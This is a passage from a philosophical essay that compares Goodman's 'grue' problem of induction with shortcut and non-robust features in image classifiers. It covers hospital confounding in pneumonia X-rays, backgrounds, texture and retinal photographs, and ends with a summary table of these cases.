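The pneumonia study fits this account closely. The hospital was linked to both the marks in the image and the recorded diagnosis. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, they removed the link to the diagnosis, and the network then did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. Pasting objects onto random backgrounds likewise removes the link between scenery and label, and redrawing photographs in random styles removes the link between texture and label. In each case, someone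 had already identified the confounder, which nobody can yet do for most non-robust features.

The account can also be too strict. Suppose all the ravens in a sample are black because they have a certain pigment, and a few white ravens elsewhere lack it. If any such dependence spoils an induction, the sample gives no support to the conclusion that all ravens are black. Sampled things nearly always have a property for some reason, so hardly any induction with a false conclusion would be good.

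Thorn and Schurz avoid this by asking how reliable an induction would be under good sampling. They simulated drawing 100 things at random from a population of 10,000. For a property that doesn't depend on which things are in the sample, the frequency in the sample differed from the frequency in the population by less than 0.04 on average, however common the property was. They also defined a grue-like property that a thing has if it is in the sample and has G, or is outside the sample and lacks G. When everything in the population has G, all 100 sampled things have the grue-like property, but only 1 per cent of the population has it, a gap of 0.99.

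This argument doesn't require the property to be simple or to have a name. A weighted sum of pixel values depends only on the picture, so a random split of a collection samples it as fairly as it samples greenness, though the collection is not a random sample of all photographs.

The lack of random sampling also changes how seriously we should take a grue-like hypothesis before seeing any evidence. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth argues that if people sample at random, and an emerald's colour is independent of when they observe it, then "all emeralds are grue" deserves a low prior probability. For example, suppose there are ten green emeralds and ten blue ones, and someone examines ten at random. All 20 are grue only if the ten examined are exactly the green ones, which has a 1 in 184,756 chance.

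The corresponding hypothesis about photographs is that cows in the collection stand on grass and many cows outside it do not. If photographers like pastures, we should expect this to be true without any coincidence. We dismiss "grue" partly because we know nobody sorts emeralds by colour before examining them, but people do choose what to photograph by how the scene looks.

### Why people believe their evidence

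Freitag objects that Jackson should have looked for dependence among our beliefs about the sample. Suppose we have drawn 99 of the 100 balls in an urn, all 99 are plastic, and we know the last one is wooden. All 99 are also "plastic or blue". If we projected this, we would conclude that the last ball is plastic or blue and, since it isn't plastic, that it is blue. That is absurd, because we have learned nothing about its colour.

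Freitag argues that we believe the 99 balls are "plastic or blue" only because we believe they are plastic, and we already know that the last ball isn't plastic. Our evidence therefore depends on evidence for a hypothesis that we know is false. "Grue" has the same fault. We know by looking that the sampled emeralds are green, but we know that they are grue only because we also know that they are in the sample, which can't be true of the other emeralds.

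We also know that a photograph shows grass by looking at it, rather than inferring it from the photograph's being in the collection. So on Freitag's account, nothing is wrong with expecting further cows to be on grass until we learn something that conflicts with it, and the grass hypothesis is in this respect like "green" rather than "grue".

Thorn and Schurz reply with a story about Tamara, who examines emeralds with a sensor that detects only whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date, but the sensor shows that every emerald in her sample is grue. When she learns that the time is t, she infers that she examined them all before t and that they are therefore green. Her belief that they are green depends on when she examined them, but her belief that they are grue does not. Freitag's account therefore supports projecting "grue", although she should surely project "green".

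Freitag doubted that realistic situations of this kind exist, but image classifiers make them easier to imagine. A network can compute a mixture such as Goh's containment directly from the pixels, without first measuring its useful and useless parts separately. For that network, the contrived feature would be the direct evidence, as it is for Tamara.

### Natural properties

In another family of answers, projectible predicates are those that pick out natural properties. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, examines a version by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who gave Quine's idea of similarity a geometric form. Gärdenfors represents colours as points in a space whose axes are hue, saturation and brightness. On his account, a natural property is a convex region, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in it. Green is convex, since a colour between two greens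 is green. If we add an axis for time, the region for "grue" jumps from green to blue at t, so it isn't convex.

Whether an image feature counts as convex depends on which space we use. Suppose a feature is present when a weighted sum of pixel values exceeds a threshold. If the sums for two images exceed it, so does the sum for every image between them in the space of pixel values. The fragile linear features that Goh studied are therefore convex in that space. "Shows a cat" probably isn't, because the image halfway between two photographs of cats is a double exposure that may show neither animal clearly. In a space of the qualities people see, the faint pattern of a fragile feature would hardly register.

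This makes Scholz's main objection more pressing, though it doesn't refute Gärdenfors, who offers convexity as a necessary condition and as a description of how people think. Scholz argues that what is natural for a mind can explain which predicates people use, but can't justify relying on them, except by appeal to their past success. He thinks justification requires kinds that exist independently of minds.

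That stricter idea fits the retina case well, since the number of branches in a blood vessel is a fact about the body whether or not anyone counts them. It helps less with shortcuts, because grass and cows are both natural and only the connection between them fails on the beach. Thorn and Schurz give naturalness a more modest role. They hold that natural properties support more reliable inductions when the sample is small, but that with a large random sample we can also project highly gerrymandered properties.

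### What a change of conditions can show

A projectible hypothesis may still be false. Freitag calls it an essential feature of induction that proper reasoning from what we know can lead to a false conclusion. Someone who had seen cows only in pastures, and had no reason to think they were unusual, could reasonably expect the next one to be on grass. Failure under a distribution shift shows that the hypothesis is false under the new distribution, but not that the predicate was like "grue" or that the induction was bad.

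Success doesn't prove that a hypothesis is projectible either. Suppose a network classifies cows either by shape or by grass. If it uses shape, it will label 90 per cent of cows on beaches correctly, and if it uses grass, only 10 per cent. Tested on 20 photographs of cows on beaches, it gets 18 right. That result is 9¹⁶ (nearly two million billion) times as likely if the network uses shape as it is if the network uses grass. But if all 20 photographs were taken in daylight, a network that uses shape by day and grass at night would have done equally well, so the test provides no evidence against the network being of that kind.

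Photographs taken at night would test it, but other rivals would remain, such as a network that switches to grass when it snows. Scorzato says that infinitely many models always fit the data, however much people collect.

We don't have to take all these rivals equally seriously. There are good reasons to suspect that darkness matters to an image classifier, and none to suspect that a calendar date does by itself. Rules that break down under a particular condition do occur in practice. Korot and colleagues' retinal network, for example, was much less accurate in eyes with damage at the fovea. A test under changed conditions is most informative when it varies something that a plausible rival depends on, and we need background knowledge to decide which rivals are plausible.

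### The cases side by side

Only the containments come close to "grue" by construction. The other cases differ mainly in how far the regularity extends and how much researchers know about its origin.

| Case | Visible to people? | Predictive in held-out tests? | Behaviour under changed conditions | Known origin? | Best-supported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared faint patterns in CIFAR-10 | No | Yes, 43.7% after fixed-target training (guessing: 10%) | Similar accuracy on a closely related test set; little evidence from other sources | No | Real regularity in the collection; may be an artefact or peculiar to that collection |
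| Perturbations peculiar to one network | No | No, 2.5% after fixed-target training | Hardly ever fool other networks | Yes, one network's decision boundary | A fault, with nothing to project |
| Containments | In part | Yes, but less than their robust part | Reverse under attack | Yes, built by arithmetic | Grue-like contrivance |
| Faint patterns in medical images | No | Yes, though visible colour may have helped | Mostly fail under corruption, except in pneumonia X-rays | No | Real regularity within a source, usually fragile |
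| Texture | Yes | Yes, 70.0% top-5 accuracy from tiny patches | Standard network falls to 16.4% on stylised images | Yes, real surfaces; cropping increases its use | Real regularity to which people give little weight |
| Backgrounds | Yes | Yes, about 40–50% from backgrounds alone (guessing: 11%) | Random backgrounds cost about 6 to 22 points | Yes, where people take photographs | Real regularity with a limited range |
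| Colour of digits | Yes | Yes, 85% | 10% when the colours reverse | Yes, the researchers' colouring | Ordinary predicate in an artificial, unstable regularity |
| Hospital marks | Markers yes, subtler traces no | Yes, AUC 0.931 on pooled hospitals | AUC between 0.641 and 0.815 in Indiana, depending on the training set | Largely, markers, machines and processing | Real association due to confounding |
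| Race in chest X-rays | No | Yes, AUC 0.98 to 0.99 for Black patients | AUC 0.955 to 0.983 at other hospitals | Disputed | Real regularity, probably from both bodies and procedures |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Partly, after training | Yes, 86.5% | 78.6% at a new hospital, and worse in damaged eyes | Partly, blood vessels and the area around the optic disc | Real regularity that people had missed |
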